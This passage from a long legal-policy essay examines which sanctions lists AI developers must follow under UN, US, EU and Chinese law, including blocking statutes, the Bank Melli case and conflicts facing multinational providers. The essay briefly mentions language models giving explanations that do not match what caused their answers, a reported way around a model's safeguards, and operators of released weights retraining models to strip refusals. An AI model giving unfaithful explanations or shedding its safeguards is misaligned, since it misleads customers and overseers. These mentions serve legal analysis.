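This decay matters most when an AI agent makes payments. If a North Korean trading firm has registered under a new name since 2024, no UN panel has been looking for it. The agent would check the new name against the UN list, find nothing and pay. Governments that still investigate such firms can add them to their own lists within days, so those lists are likely to be more current on the parties the UN list is meant to cover.

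### Could the list still serve as a minimum?

A defender of the UN list can concede most of this and still argue that a provider should at least refuse to serve the parties on it. The provider would then need other reasons, or other lists, to decide whether to serve the Russian drone maker. The veto would do less damage, because the provider would not assume that it can serve anyone who isn't on the list.

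This works best for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. Russia and China apply it, and China's foreign ministry hosts the UN (2025) notices that amend it. The committee kept updating it despite the deadlock, and the Ombudsperson can review its entries. The North Korean entries are also uncontested, but they are ageing. The Iranian entries could stay in the minimum only if the provider accepted the Secretariat's reading. An honest provider would mark them as disputed.

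A minimum should also contain only people whom it is right to refuse, and the UN's procedures do not guarantee this. Outside the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, the consensus rule that makes it hard to add names also makes it hard to remove them. The Iraq sanctions, for example, were aimed at Saddam Hussein's government. The committee for Iraq listed Munir al-Qubaysi in April 2004 and delisted him only in December 2025 (UN, 2025), almost nineteen years after Saddam's death.

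Using the UN list as a minimum would also change few decisions, since a provider that follows the American or European list already refuses nearly everyone on the UN's. But the UN list gives the provider a better explanation to offer the person refused. A provider can tell a customer in Nairobi that Kenya itself has to freeze the assets of an Al-Qaida financier, whereas if it refuses a judge of the International Criminal Court, it can only say that the United States has listed her.

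## Which lists must an AI developer follow by law?

A developer must follow its own government's list, but it can decide for itself whether to treat the UN's list as a minimum. An American developer must follow the SDN List even if it objects to the listing of judges, a French developer must follow the EU's list, and a Chinese developer must follow China's. These duties still leave many decisions to the developer, because answering most questions people ask a chatbot transfers nothing to a listed party.

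### Who must obey OFAC

OFAC's rules bind "US persons": American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The Iran and Cuba programmes also bind foreign subsidiaries that Americans own or control. OFAC can also penalise foreigners for causing a US person to commit a violation, as Shaheen, Connor and colleagues explain in *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (2026). A Singaporean start-up might do this by reselling an American model to a listed customer without telling the American supplier.

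Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that did not know its customer was on the list, though it treats careful companies more leniently. IEEPA's penalty section (50 U.S.C. § 1705) caps the fine at a few hundred thousand dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

Microsoft's settlement with OFAC in 2023 involved problems that an AI provider could easily have. The company paid almost $3 million over more than 1,300 apparent violations, in which its software and services reached listed parties and users in places such as Cuba, Iran and Crimea. Microsoft sold through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. Its screening also missed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and unlisted companies owned by listed parties.

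OFAC's 50 Percent Rule blocks a company, even one not named on a sanctions list, if listed owners together hold at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Suppose a listed man owns 30 per cent of a shipping company and his listed brother owns 20 per cent. Together they own half, so the company is blocked. If the shipping company owns half of a software firm, that firm is blocked too. If the brothers sold one per cent of the shipping company to a genuine outsider, the rule would no longer apply to either business, though OFAC advises caution with companies just below the threshold.

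Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule. If a company's chairman is on the sanctions list but owns no shares, the company isn't blocked, though he cannot sign its contract with an American supplier. A model cannot determine from a conversation who owns or controls a company, so the provider has to look up the owners when the company opens an account.

### When an answer counts as a service

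OFAC has no separate rules for AI. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) argues that the existing rules apply whatever technology a company uses, so a consultancy barred from advising a client may not use a model to do it. On this view, selling a subscription, providing access through an API (which lets other programs use the model) and customising a model can all count as services.

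Sanctions can prohibit a service even if it is free. OFAC's Iran regulations include a licence that lets Americans supply the Iranian government with services that anyone can use free of charge. Americans wouldn't need that licence if the ban didn't cover free services. Giving a blocked person a free chatbot account is therefore probably prohibited, even if he uses it only to find recipes.

A separate criminal statute (18 U.S.C. § 2339B) forbids knowingly giving "material support", which includes training and expert advice, to groups that the State Department lists as foreign terrorist organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied the statute to Americans who wanted to teach a listed Kurdish group how to petition the United Nations peacefully. The Court distinguished such teaching from independent advocacy, which remains legal. A developer that knew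 such a group was using its chatbot could not defend itself by pointing out that the advice was harmless.

### A worked case: IT services for Russia

Some prohibitions apply to people who are not on any list. In June 2024 OFAC issued a determination under Executive Order 14071 that, since September 2024, has forbidden US persons to supply certain IT services to anyone located in Russia. The ban covers IT consultancy and design, as well as IT support and cloud services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. OFAC's definition of consultancy and design includes developing software and giving assistance or advice about developing it.

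Suppose an unlisted furniture maker in Kazan employs a programmer, and she has access to an American AI service.

She orders a custom stock-control program and asks the provider to fit it into the firm's systems. This is the clearest violation, because the provider would be designing and implementing software for a person in Russia. If she instead uses an assistant built into an American cloud-based planning package, the package itself is prohibited, whatever she asks the assistant.

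When she asks an ordinary chatbot why one line of her code fails, the answer is "assistance" with software development in the plain sense of the word. But OFAC seems to have had consulting contracts in mind, and the determination does not refer to chatbots. A cautious lawyer would see a risk here, though it is hard to call the answer a clear violation.

She may also ask the model to translate an email to a Turkish supplier. That is not one of the prohibited IT services, and the United States has no general ban on services to Russia. But if she asks the model to prepare the firm's accounts, other determinations under the same order become relevant, because they restrict accounting, management consulting and engineering, among other services.

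The determination does not apply to certain software that the Commerce Department has licensed or authorised, or to services for a Russian company that Americans own or control. It does apply to a service routed through a reseller in Dubai if someone in Russia ultimately receives the benefit.

A provider could obey this determination by examining each request from Russia or by serving nobody there. The law does not require the second option, but strict liability makes it attractive, since one missed request can lead to a fine.

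### The exemption for information

Congress has removed information from most of OFAC's control. The Berman Amendment of 1988, now part of IEEPA (50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3)), bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs and news wire feeds. An American publisher can therefore sell a finished book in Tehran without OFAC's permission.

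OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its Iran regulations (31 CFR § 560.210(c)) exclude material that is not "fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, as well as substantive changes to existing material. In 2003 OFAC told the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes journals, that editing articles by Iranian authors required a licence. It changed its position on the IEEE's editing a few months later. Other publishers then sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence for ordinary publishing, including editing. A chatbot that tightens a chapter for an Iranian novelist gives much the same help as an editor.

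It is unsettled whether text that a model generates on request was "fully created" beforehand. The text did not exist when the user asked for it, so it resembles commissioned work. *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) supports that reading. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software to Iranian companies and agreed to supply technology for their plants. The court accepted OFAC's distinction between material in general circulation and material made to order.

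Developers have two good replies. The words "fully created" come from OFAC, not the statute. The *Amirnazmi* court also deferred to OFAC's interpretation of an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Developers could also reply that every answer exists on the provider's server before it reaches the user, but this is weaker because chatbots usually send text while they are still generating it.

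Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says a model and its outputs are arguably informational materials, and reports that a company has argued this in court. If judges agreed, OFAC would lose much of its power over what chatbots write for people in sanctioned countries, but would keep its power over payments and probably over software built for a particular client.

### Licences for internet communication

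Even where the exemption does not apply, OFAC has licensed many online services. Its Iran licence (31 CFR § 560.540) began in 2010 with free services for personal communication, to support "the free flow of information to individual Iranian citizens". OFAC later added paid services and dropped the word "personal". According to OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), the licence now covers chat, email, e-learning platforms and "automated translation", as well as cloud services that support any other authorised or exempt transaction.

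A translation model clearly fits this wording, and a language tutor probably does. General chatbots are harder to classify because they can both draft letters and run a payroll. OFAC counts office productivity programs as software that enables communication, but not enterprise management software such as payroll. It also requires each program in a bundle to qualify separately, but that requirement does not fit a single model with many uses.

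The licence does not cover blocked persons, except for the free services for the Iranian government. OFAC expects providers to take "reasonable, risk-based measures" to keep blocked persons out. A cloud company must check a foreign customer that serves Iranians, but OFAC does not generally expect the company to examine what each Iranian does with an authorised service.

Cuba's licence (31 CFR § 515.578) also covers translation and e-learning. OFAC's *What types of internet-based services are authorized under general license?* explains that it extends to software design and business consulting that support online communication. Under this licence, an American model could therefore help a Cuban design a messaging app, but it could not host a website that promotes tourism.

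The Russian licence discussed earlier with the International Criminal Court has similar wording on communication but does not list automated translation. This omission matters less in Russia, because Americans need a licence there only for services that a specific rule prohibits.

### Humanitarian exceptions

Unlike these licences, Resolution 2664, the humanitarian exemption of December 2022, depends on who provides the aid. It covers the UN and its agencies, humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly, and charities that take part in UN aid plans, along with their employees and implementing partners. A local charity with no such connection cannot rely on it. The resolution lifts only the asset freeze, so a charity's agent still may not supply a listed militia with military training or weapons.

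The exemption concerns UN sanctions, and each state has to write it into its own law. OFAC did so on 20 December 2022 and also added general licences to many programmes that have no UN counterpart. These licences cover charities' work on health, education and disaster relief, among other things. They generally do not allow payments to a blocked person, except for items such as taxes, permits and public utilities. In the earlier example, a militia sells electricity to a clinic. If the United States alone had listed that militia, an American charity's agent could probably still pay for the electricity, provided OFAC had issued such a licence for that programme.

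### The duties of an EU developer

EU sanctions bind EU citizens anywhere, companies formed under a member state's law, and everyone on EU territory. They also apply to any business done wholly or partly in the EU. An American developer that sells subscriptions in Paris must therefore follow both the EU's list and OFAC's for that business.

Liability is milder in the European Union than in the United States. Under Regulation 269/2014, which freezes assets over Russia's actions against Ukraine, a company is not liable for a breach it did not know about and had no reasonable cause to suspect. Member states enforce the rules and set the penalties.

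The EU has gone further than the United States in restricting AI itself. Its 19th sanctions package against Russia amended Regulation 833/2014, which contains the EU's main trade and services restrictions against Russia (European Commission, *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the package bans supplying AI services to the Russian government or Russian entities from 25 November 2025. The ban covers access to models for training, fine-tuning and inference (running a model to get answers). Another law firm, Willkie, notes that an EU company needs prior authorisation even to supply AI services to its own Russian subsidiary.

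The EU and American rules treat the furniture maker in Kazan very differently, though neither side has listed the firm or its programmer. A French provider must deny the firm access to its model, even to translate an email, because the firm is a Russian entity. An American provider may translate the email but may not build the stock-control program. If the programmer uses a private account at home for a hobby, the EU ban does not apply because she is not an entity. The American determination still might, because it covers everyone located in Russia.

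### The duties of a Chinese developer

China's revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, in force since January 2025, requires every organisation and individual to act on certain lists, including the government's own list of terrorists and the foreign ministry's notices of UN financial sanctions. A Chinese company must stop providing "financial and other services" or assets to any listed party and to organisations that party controls. The wording seems broad enough to include an AI subscription.

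Organisations in China must also carry out the country's countermeasures under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. An order may freeze a target's property in China or forbid dealings with the target, so the developer has to read what each announcement prohibits. A listing that only bans a company from trade "related to China" leaves some doubt about whether a Chinese developer may sell that company an AI subscription abroad.

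A Chinese developer has no general duty to follow the SDN List. American rules can still affect it if it uses American banks or data centres, and the US government may threaten it with secondary sanctions. China may also punish it for complying with foreign sanctions, as the next section explains.

### How UN lists reach a company

UN listings bind companies only through national or EU law, so a listing binds an American developer only after the President or OFAC acts. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court held that private parties could not enforce a Security Council resolution on Namibia in an American court.

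A name on the UN list but not on the SDN List is therefore not automatically blocked in the United States. An American developer must also keep refusing someone the UN has removed until OFAC removes him too. British law requires a British developer to refuse Malek Ashtar University, regardless of who is right about resolution 2231.

### Control by letter instead of by list

A government can also restrict access to an AI model without putting any of its users on a sanctions list. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an American AI company that had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access the models. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

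Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, but according to The Next Web (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

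The order covered billions of people and named none, so name screening would have been useless. It also had no delisting procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to. On 26 June the department produced a list of "trusted partners" who could use Mythos without a licence. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

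The order's legal basis is doubtful. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, though the order also applied to Canadians. Export law normally covers only items that someone sends or releases, and a user who receives an answer never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, as Lawfare notes, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

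The department's best reply is that access begins to resemble a transfer if foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on many of its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, yet the rules do not treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

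The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since restricted remote access to computing power through a published rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, so it can apply to a company that is on no list. The rule also removed an unenforced control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

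### Which requests the law decides

The marks below concern sanctions law only. They assume that each developer operates solely in its home jurisdiction and has no special licence.

| Request | US developer | EU developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Al-Qaida financier on the UN list wants an account | Required to refuse | Required to refuse | Required to refuse |
| A company wants an account; a man on the SDN List alone owns half of it | Required to refuse | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
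| A judge of the International Criminal Court on the SDN List wants an account | Required to refuse | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
| A student on no list asks about the history of a listed militia | Permitted to help | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
| An unlisted firm in Kazan orders a custom stock-control program | Required to refuse, unless an exclusion applies | Required to refuse | Permitted to help |
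| The same firm wants an email translated | Permitted to help | Required to refuse | Permitted to help |
| A private person in Kazan asks why her hobby code fails | Legally unclear | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
| A private person in Tehran wants an email translated | Permitted to help | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
| A shopkeeper in Tehran asks for a business plan | Legally unclear | Permitted to help | Permitted to help |
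| A UN agency's agent pays a clinic that buys power from a UN-listed militia | Permitted to help | Permitted to help | Legally unclear |
| Lockheed Martin wants a subscription | Permitted to help | Permitted to help | Legally unclear |

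## What happens when one state forbids complying with another's list?

A developer that sells its model in several countries has to follow several sanctions laws at once, which is often awkward but possible. For example, if American law requires it to refuse a customer and German law leaves the choice open, it can obey both by refusing. But if one state requires the refusal and another forbids it, the developer breaks a law whatever it does. Laws that forbid compliance with foreign sanctions are called blocking laws, and both the EU and China have them.

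### The EU blocking statute

The European Union's blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), applies only to the foreign laws named in its annex. In the August 2018 version, these were all American laws on Cuba and Iran. The annex does not include the SDN List as a whole, so a French provider that turns away a Brazilian company because OFAC has listed it does not break the statute.

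The main prohibition, in Article 5, bars anyone bound by the statute from complying with an annexed law, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". The last phrase seems broad enough to include ignoring a new customer's application. Article 6 lets European companies recover damages from whoever harmed them by applying such a law. A company must also tell the European Commission within 30 days if an annexed law affects its interests. The Commission can authorise a company to comply if disobeying the law would seriously damage the company or the EU.

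The statute binds every company incorporated in the EU, including the German subsidiary of an American developer. The Commission's 2018 guidance exempts a branch, because it has no legal personality apart from its American parent. But the statute also binds individuals who work in the EU in a professional capacity, so it may still bind the branch's staff.

### Bank Melli v Telekom Deutschland

The leading case on the statute concerned phone and internet contracts between Telekom Deutschland and Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany. The bank had always paid on time. Telekom belonged to a group that earned about half its turnover in the United States. In November 2018, after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States restored secondary sanctions on foreigners who dealt with the bank. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect.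 It did the same to at least four other listed companies with links to Iran.

A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the ordinary notice periods ended. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason. The bank argued that the only reason was the American sanctions, and an appeal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the statute. *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) settled three points.

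First, the prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A court in Cologne had held the opposite. The Court of Justice reasoned that these sanctions can work through threat alone, so a prohibition that applied only after an order would not counteract them.

Second, the statute does not require a company to explain why it is ending a contract with someone on the SDN List. An unexplained termination is lawful if the company's motive had nothing to do with the annexed laws, for example if the contract was losing money, but unlawful if the company wanted to comply with one of those laws, even if it never admits this.

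The customer would normally have to prove the motive, but the company usually holds the evidence, which may be a business secret. The Court therefore shifted the burden of proof for cases where all the evidence before the national court suggests at first sight that the company was complying with an annexed law. The company then has to prove that it was not. Such evidence might resemble Telekom's conduct, which included dropping five listed customers within days of the sanctions' return.

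Third, the remedy must be proportionate. Under German law, a termination that breaks a statutory prohibition is void, so Telekom would have to keep serving the bank. The Court accepted this unless the effects on Telekom would be disproportionate. The German judges had to weigh the statute's aims against how likely Telekom was to lose business in the United States, and how much. They could hold it against Telekom that it had never asked the Commission for an authorisation. German law also allows a fine of up to €500,000, which must itself be proportionate and take account of any order to keep the contract.

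The proportionality test weakens the statute where American pressure is strongest, because a company that would lose half its turnover has a better argument for dropping the customer than one that would lose little. An AI company in Frankfurt that depends on an American parent, American chips or a licensed American model would have a strong argument. The Commission's criteria for authorisations also favour such a company, because they include ties to a parent company in the sanctioning state and the loss of inputs that the company cannot reasonably replace. But the Hamburg appeal court expected the Commission to grant authorisations sparingly.

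EU law sometimes protects a listed customer without the blocking statute. In 2022 a Slovenian bank refused a man a basic payment account because OFAC had listed him, though he was on neither the EU's list nor the UN's. *Banking services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Jenec*, reports the ruling that the listing alone did not justify the refusal. The bank may still count the American listing as one factor in an individual assessment, as Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board explains in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-81/24*. The man's claim rested on EU residents' right to a basic bank account. There is no comparable right to a chatbot, so *Jenec* gives little direct help to someone an AI provider turns away.

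### Should the statute cover the sanctions on the Criminal Court?

The EU's blocking statute does not stop European companies from obeying the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, because its annex does not include Executive Order 14203, which imposes them. *Defending Justice*, by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, argued in April 2025 for adding the order. The United States listed Al-Haq five months later. Slovenia, the home country of one of the first four judges listed, also asked the EU to use the statute, according to JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions*.

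The Commission can amend the annex itself, and the change takes effect after two months unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. Either can extend that period by four months. The main American licence for dealings with the Court ends on 7 April 2027. For the change to take effect before then, the Commission would have to act by early February, unless the Parliament and the Council both agreed to shorten the wait.

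Support for activating the statute has grown since the United States listed the Court itself in October 2026. The Dutch foreign minister called the statute a "nuclear option" but asked Brussels to prepare it, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that the Commission should act before the licence expires. On 25 November the European Parliament voted 438 to 168 to adopt a report calling for the EU to update and activate the statute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*.

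The Commission has neither committed to using the statute nor ruled it out. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the EU would use it. He told reporters that diplomacy was continuing and that the Commission had published a notice reassuring companies that they should keep serving the Court, Anews reports.

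The International Criminal Court's registrar has asked the European Commission to tell companies what their obligations are, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*. A company could reasonably want more than a notice encouraging it to serve the Court, because such a notice neither protects it from American penalties nor forbids it to stop.

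The statute's record is the best argument against relying on it. Social Europe, which supports activation, concedes that most European companies stopped trading with Cuba and Iran despite the statute, because they did not want to lose their American business. It expects a better result this time, since companies that supply the Court with catering or electricity have less to lose in the United States. This is plausible for caterers, but less so for the banks, cloud companies and AI providers that the Court also needs.

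Another possible problem is that Article 1 describes the statute as protecting people engaged in trade or capital movements between the EU and other countries. A Dutch company that sells lunches to a court in The Hague may not fit that description, so adding the executive order to the annex might leave some of the Court's suppliers unprotected. Adding it would still affect AI developers. A French developer with international business could no longer drop the Court because of the American order. An American developer's Irish subsidiary would be in a harder position once the licence ended, because EU law would forbid it to obey an order that its parent had to follow.

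### China's counter-sanctions laws

China's rules cover more foreign measures than the EU's, because they do not depend on a fixed annex. Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign states' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. An injured Chinese party can sue to stop the conduct and recover its losses, even if no ministry has declared the foreign measure improper.

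Chinese maritime courts have heard the best-known cases. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised a *Foreign Policy* article on them, describes two.

In the first case, in Nanjing in 2024, a Swiss company stopped paying a Chinese subcontractor almost $12 million for work on a ship after the United States put the subcontractor on a sanctions list. The subcontractor persuaded the court to arrest the ship, although construction continued. The parties settled after the Swiss company obtained an exemption from the sanctions. The arrest gave the subcontractor leverage without a final judgment on who was right.

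In 2025, the Shanghai Maritime Court ruled against a Singaporean shipping company that had refused to deliver electronic goods to a Hong Kong manufacturer after learning that the manufacturer was on the US Entity List. The court treated the refusal as carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure. China's Supreme People's Court later included the case among six model maritime cases, to guide lower courts in similar disputes.

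Larger defendants may follow. In early 2026, a Chinese energy company sued Citigroup in Shanghai and JPMorgan Chase in Beijing over payments the banks had frozen for fear of breaking American sanctions. The cases concern $40.5 million and are still pending, according to Minval.

China's Blocking Rules, which the commerce ministry issued in 2021, work more like the EU statute. The ministry names a foreign measure and forbids compliance with it. It first did so on 2 May 2026, for American sanctions on five Chinese petrochemical companies accused of buying Iranian oil. Minval describes the order as forbidding the five to comply. Jones Day's commentary on Mondaq describes it as forbidding organisations and individuals to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on the five. The second description makes more sense, since complying would mean that the companies' trading partners stop dealing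 with them. The five have few ties to American finance, so the order was a fairly safe first test.

Decree 835, which the State Council issued in April 2026, goes further. It lets the justice ministry decide whether a foreign measure improperly extends a state's power beyond its own territory. The ministry considers international law, the foreign state's connection to the conduct, and the harm to China. Companies and individuals can ask it to investigate. If the ministry finds a measure improper, it can forbid people in China to comply, and those who disobey may face lawsuits and criminal prosecution.

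Foreigners who "promote or participate in implementing" such a measure can be put on the Malicious Entity List. Penalties include fines, asset freezes and restrictions on transferring data, and can extend to any company that a listed party "actually controls", however few of its shares that party owns. Limits on data transfers could harm an AI company more than a fine, because it may need to move prompts and usage records between countries to run its service.

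China has so far used the decree against EU investigations rather than sanctions lists. In May, the justice ministry objected to a subsidy investigation of the security-equipment maker Nuctech. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) reports that in August the ministry also objected to an investigation of a Chinese e-commerce group. That month China also sanctioned American businesses for supporting foreign measures, including some that did due diligence. A developer that sold an AI tool for screening Chinese suppliers against American lists would be doing similar work.

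### One request in Washington, Frankfurt and Shanghai

Suppose an American developer serves one model from Washington and through subsidiaries in Frankfurt and Shanghai. A company on a US list opens an account and asks the model to draft a supply contract. Whether the model should refuse depends on both the company and the city it is served from. The table treats each office as if it could act alone and assumes that no licence applies.

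| Company asking for the contract | Washington | Frankfurt | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian shipping company that only the United States has listed | Must refuse | May choose | May choose |
| CEDINIQ, the Cuban nickel research centre | Must refuse | May not refuse in order to obey the American Cuba laws | May choose |
| One of the five Chinese petrochemical companies | Must refuse | Legally unclear | May not refuse in order to obey the American sanctions |
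| A Shenzhen electronics maker on the Entity List only | May usually help | May choose | A refusal because of the list invites a lawsuit |

The developer can avoid a conflict over the Brazilian company by refusing it in all three cities, which would not break any of these laws. However, the refusals in Frankfurt and Shanghai would apply American policy where local law does not require it.

The Frankfurt subsidiary faces a true conflict over CEDINIQ. Because the subsidiary is American-owned, US regulations on Cuba require it to refuse. The EU statute lists those regulations in its annex and forbids the subsidiary to comply with them.

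American law forbids the parent to provide services to the petrochemical company, while Chinese law forbids the Shanghai subsidiary to refuse the company because of the American sanctions. Whether EU law also forbids such a refusal in Frankfurt depends on which American law the sanctions rest on. The EU annex includes statutes that penalise dealings in Iranian oil, but OFAC can also list a buyer under an executive order that the annex does not name.

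The electronics maker's case is the easiest to get wrong. Drafting an ordinary contract normally supplies none of the goods or technology that the Entity List restricts. A developer that treated every American list as an asset freeze would still refuse to draft the contract. Much like the shipping company in Singapore, it would then risk a lawsuit in China over a refusal that American law never required.

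### When the refusal becomes evidence

If the model in Frankfurt tells CEDINIQ, "I can't draft this contract because your company is on OFAC's sanctions list," the customer has written evidence, from the operator's own system, that the operator is following American sanctions. In *Bank Melli*, the Court shifted the burden of proof because customers can rarely get such evidence from the company that drops them. Since this customer would have the transcript, the operator would probably have to prove that it had refused for some other reason.

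The statement might not be true, because language models can give explanations that do not match what caused their answers. A model might mention OFAC when a fraud filter had stopped the request. The operator would then have to use its internal records to disprove its own product's explanation.

Even if a model's refusals left out the word "OFAC", a customer could still find evidence that they followed the SDN List. The customer could send the same request twice, once with a listed company's name and once with an unlisted one, and repeat the test for a hundred other names. If the model refused only the requests naming listed companies, the pattern would suggest that the list was the reason. Bank Melli could point to a handful of cancellations, but anyone with an account can test a chatbot thousands of times.

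The same risk exists in China. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm warns that multinationals may face enforcement if they tell Chinese staff to cite foreign sanctions when ending contracts, and suggests that citing other business reasons could avoid this. The advice is sound only if those reasons are true. An operator that invented one would be lying to its customer, and its screening rules might later expose the lie in court.

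A model should therefore not explain a sanctions decision that it did not make and cannot verify. It could tell the customer that the account cannot use the service and how to ask for a review. A person who knows the local law could then give the reasons, or lawfully decline to. The operator should still keep an accurate record of the decision. Skadden's *European Court of Justice* (2026) advises European financial institutions that good documentation of their screening will help them justify a decision. The record will also be evidence of any unlawful motive.

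### Ways out of a true conflict

Giving each region its own rules, so that the model refuses in Washington and helps in Frankfurt, works for a German developer with its own model and no American business. It is harder for a subsidiary of an American company, because if the parent runs the servers or maintains the model, it is helping to supply the service. OFAC's Iran regulations (31 CFR § 560.417) also forbid Americans to refer Iranian business to a foreign company when they cannot accept it themselves. A system that automatically sent such requests from Washington to Frankfurt could therefore break American law.

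Regional rules must depend on which company provides the service as well as where the user is. The EU statute binds the Frankfurt subsidiary even if CEDINIQ's staff write to it from Havana. A filter based on internet addresses would place them in Cuba and might apply the wrong law.

The developer could instead leave a market. If it had no subsidiary, staff or assets in China, a Chinese court would have little to seize, though under Decree 835 China claims authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country, a term the decree doesn't define. Every customer in China would lose the service, and nearly all of them are on no list. A narrower withdrawal wouldn't work in Frankfurt, because a subsidiary that closed every Cuban account to satisfy American law would be doing what Article 5 forbids.

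A licence resolves the conflict more completely, because it removes one of the two duties. The developer could ask OFAC for permission to serve CEDINIQ, or ask the Commission for permission to refuse it. Decree 835 also provides for exemptions, according to the law firm's note on Mondaq. The parties to the Nanjing dispute settled once the Swiss company had obtained its American exemption. But licences take time and usually cover particular dealings, so they suit a valuable business customer better than a stranger who needs one contract drafted the same day. A provider still has good reason to apply early, since Telekom's failure to ask the Commission could count against it.

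Refusing without giving a reason is easier, and EU law permits it if the real motive is lawful. If the real motive is to obey a law listed in the annex to the EU's blocking statute, the refusal is still a breach, and withholding the reason only makes it harder to prove. Withholding the reason also harms people whom the screening has confused with someone on a list, because they can't correct a mistake that nobody tells them about.

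When none of these responses works, companies tend to obey the state that can hurt them most. For Telekom, a German fine of at most half a million euros was small compared with the American business it might lose. China can threaten a company's access to Chinese customers, minerals and data, though it cannot cut the company off from the dollar. In a true conflict, a developer's choice may therefore depend more on where it earns its money than on which state had the better reason to list the customer.

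### Released weights

Regional rules depend on the developer running the model. But some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone, including companies in Washington and Shanghai, can download the same file and run the model on their own computers. The developer then has no account to screen and may not know who is using the model, or where.

If the developer has trained that file to refuse companies on the SDN List, it will tend to refuse them in both cities. The company in Shanghai might turn away one of the five petrochemical firms without having chosen to follow American sanctions, and then have to explain the refusal to a Chinese court. If OFAC later changes its list, the developer cannot update the copies that people have already downloaded.

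The developer could train the model to follow different rules depending on where it is told it is running, but this would work only if the people running the model were honest. They write the instruction that gives the location, and they can also retrain the model to remove the refusals. A developer that releases weights can avoid building in one state's list by leaving sanctions lists out of the model's training. Each company that runs the model can then add the screening its own law requires and update it when the list changes.

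## What do AI developers and models do now?

Anthropic's published rules leave sanctions mostly to account checks and the customer's own law. Its *Usage Policy* sets universal standards for everyone who sends input to its products, including people who chat with its model Claude and people who use other companies' software built on Claude. Those standards do not mention the SDN List, the UN's list or any other sanctions list. They forbid users to break "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", so the lists that matter depend on where the user is.

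Anthropic must obey American law wherever the user is. Its commercial terms in January 2026 required Anthropic to comply with the laws on providing the service and the customer to comply with the laws on using it. A Brazilian company on the SDN List therefore can't claim an account just because Brazil allows it to have one.

Other large developers have a similar clause. According to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all tell users not to violate local laws. Such a clause covers the UN's list wherever national law enforces it, even if the developer never mentions the UN. But the clause binds the user, so a developer can close the account of someone who breaks it and still has to decide separately what the model should refuse.

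Two of Anthropic's standards overlap with sanctions more directly. One forbids users to design or modify weapons, or to mount them on drones. This standard rules out helping the militia's engineer make his drone carry a heavier load if the load is a bomb, whether or not anyone has listed the militia. Anthropic can adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, so the customer's identity still matters, but as a reason to allow a use.

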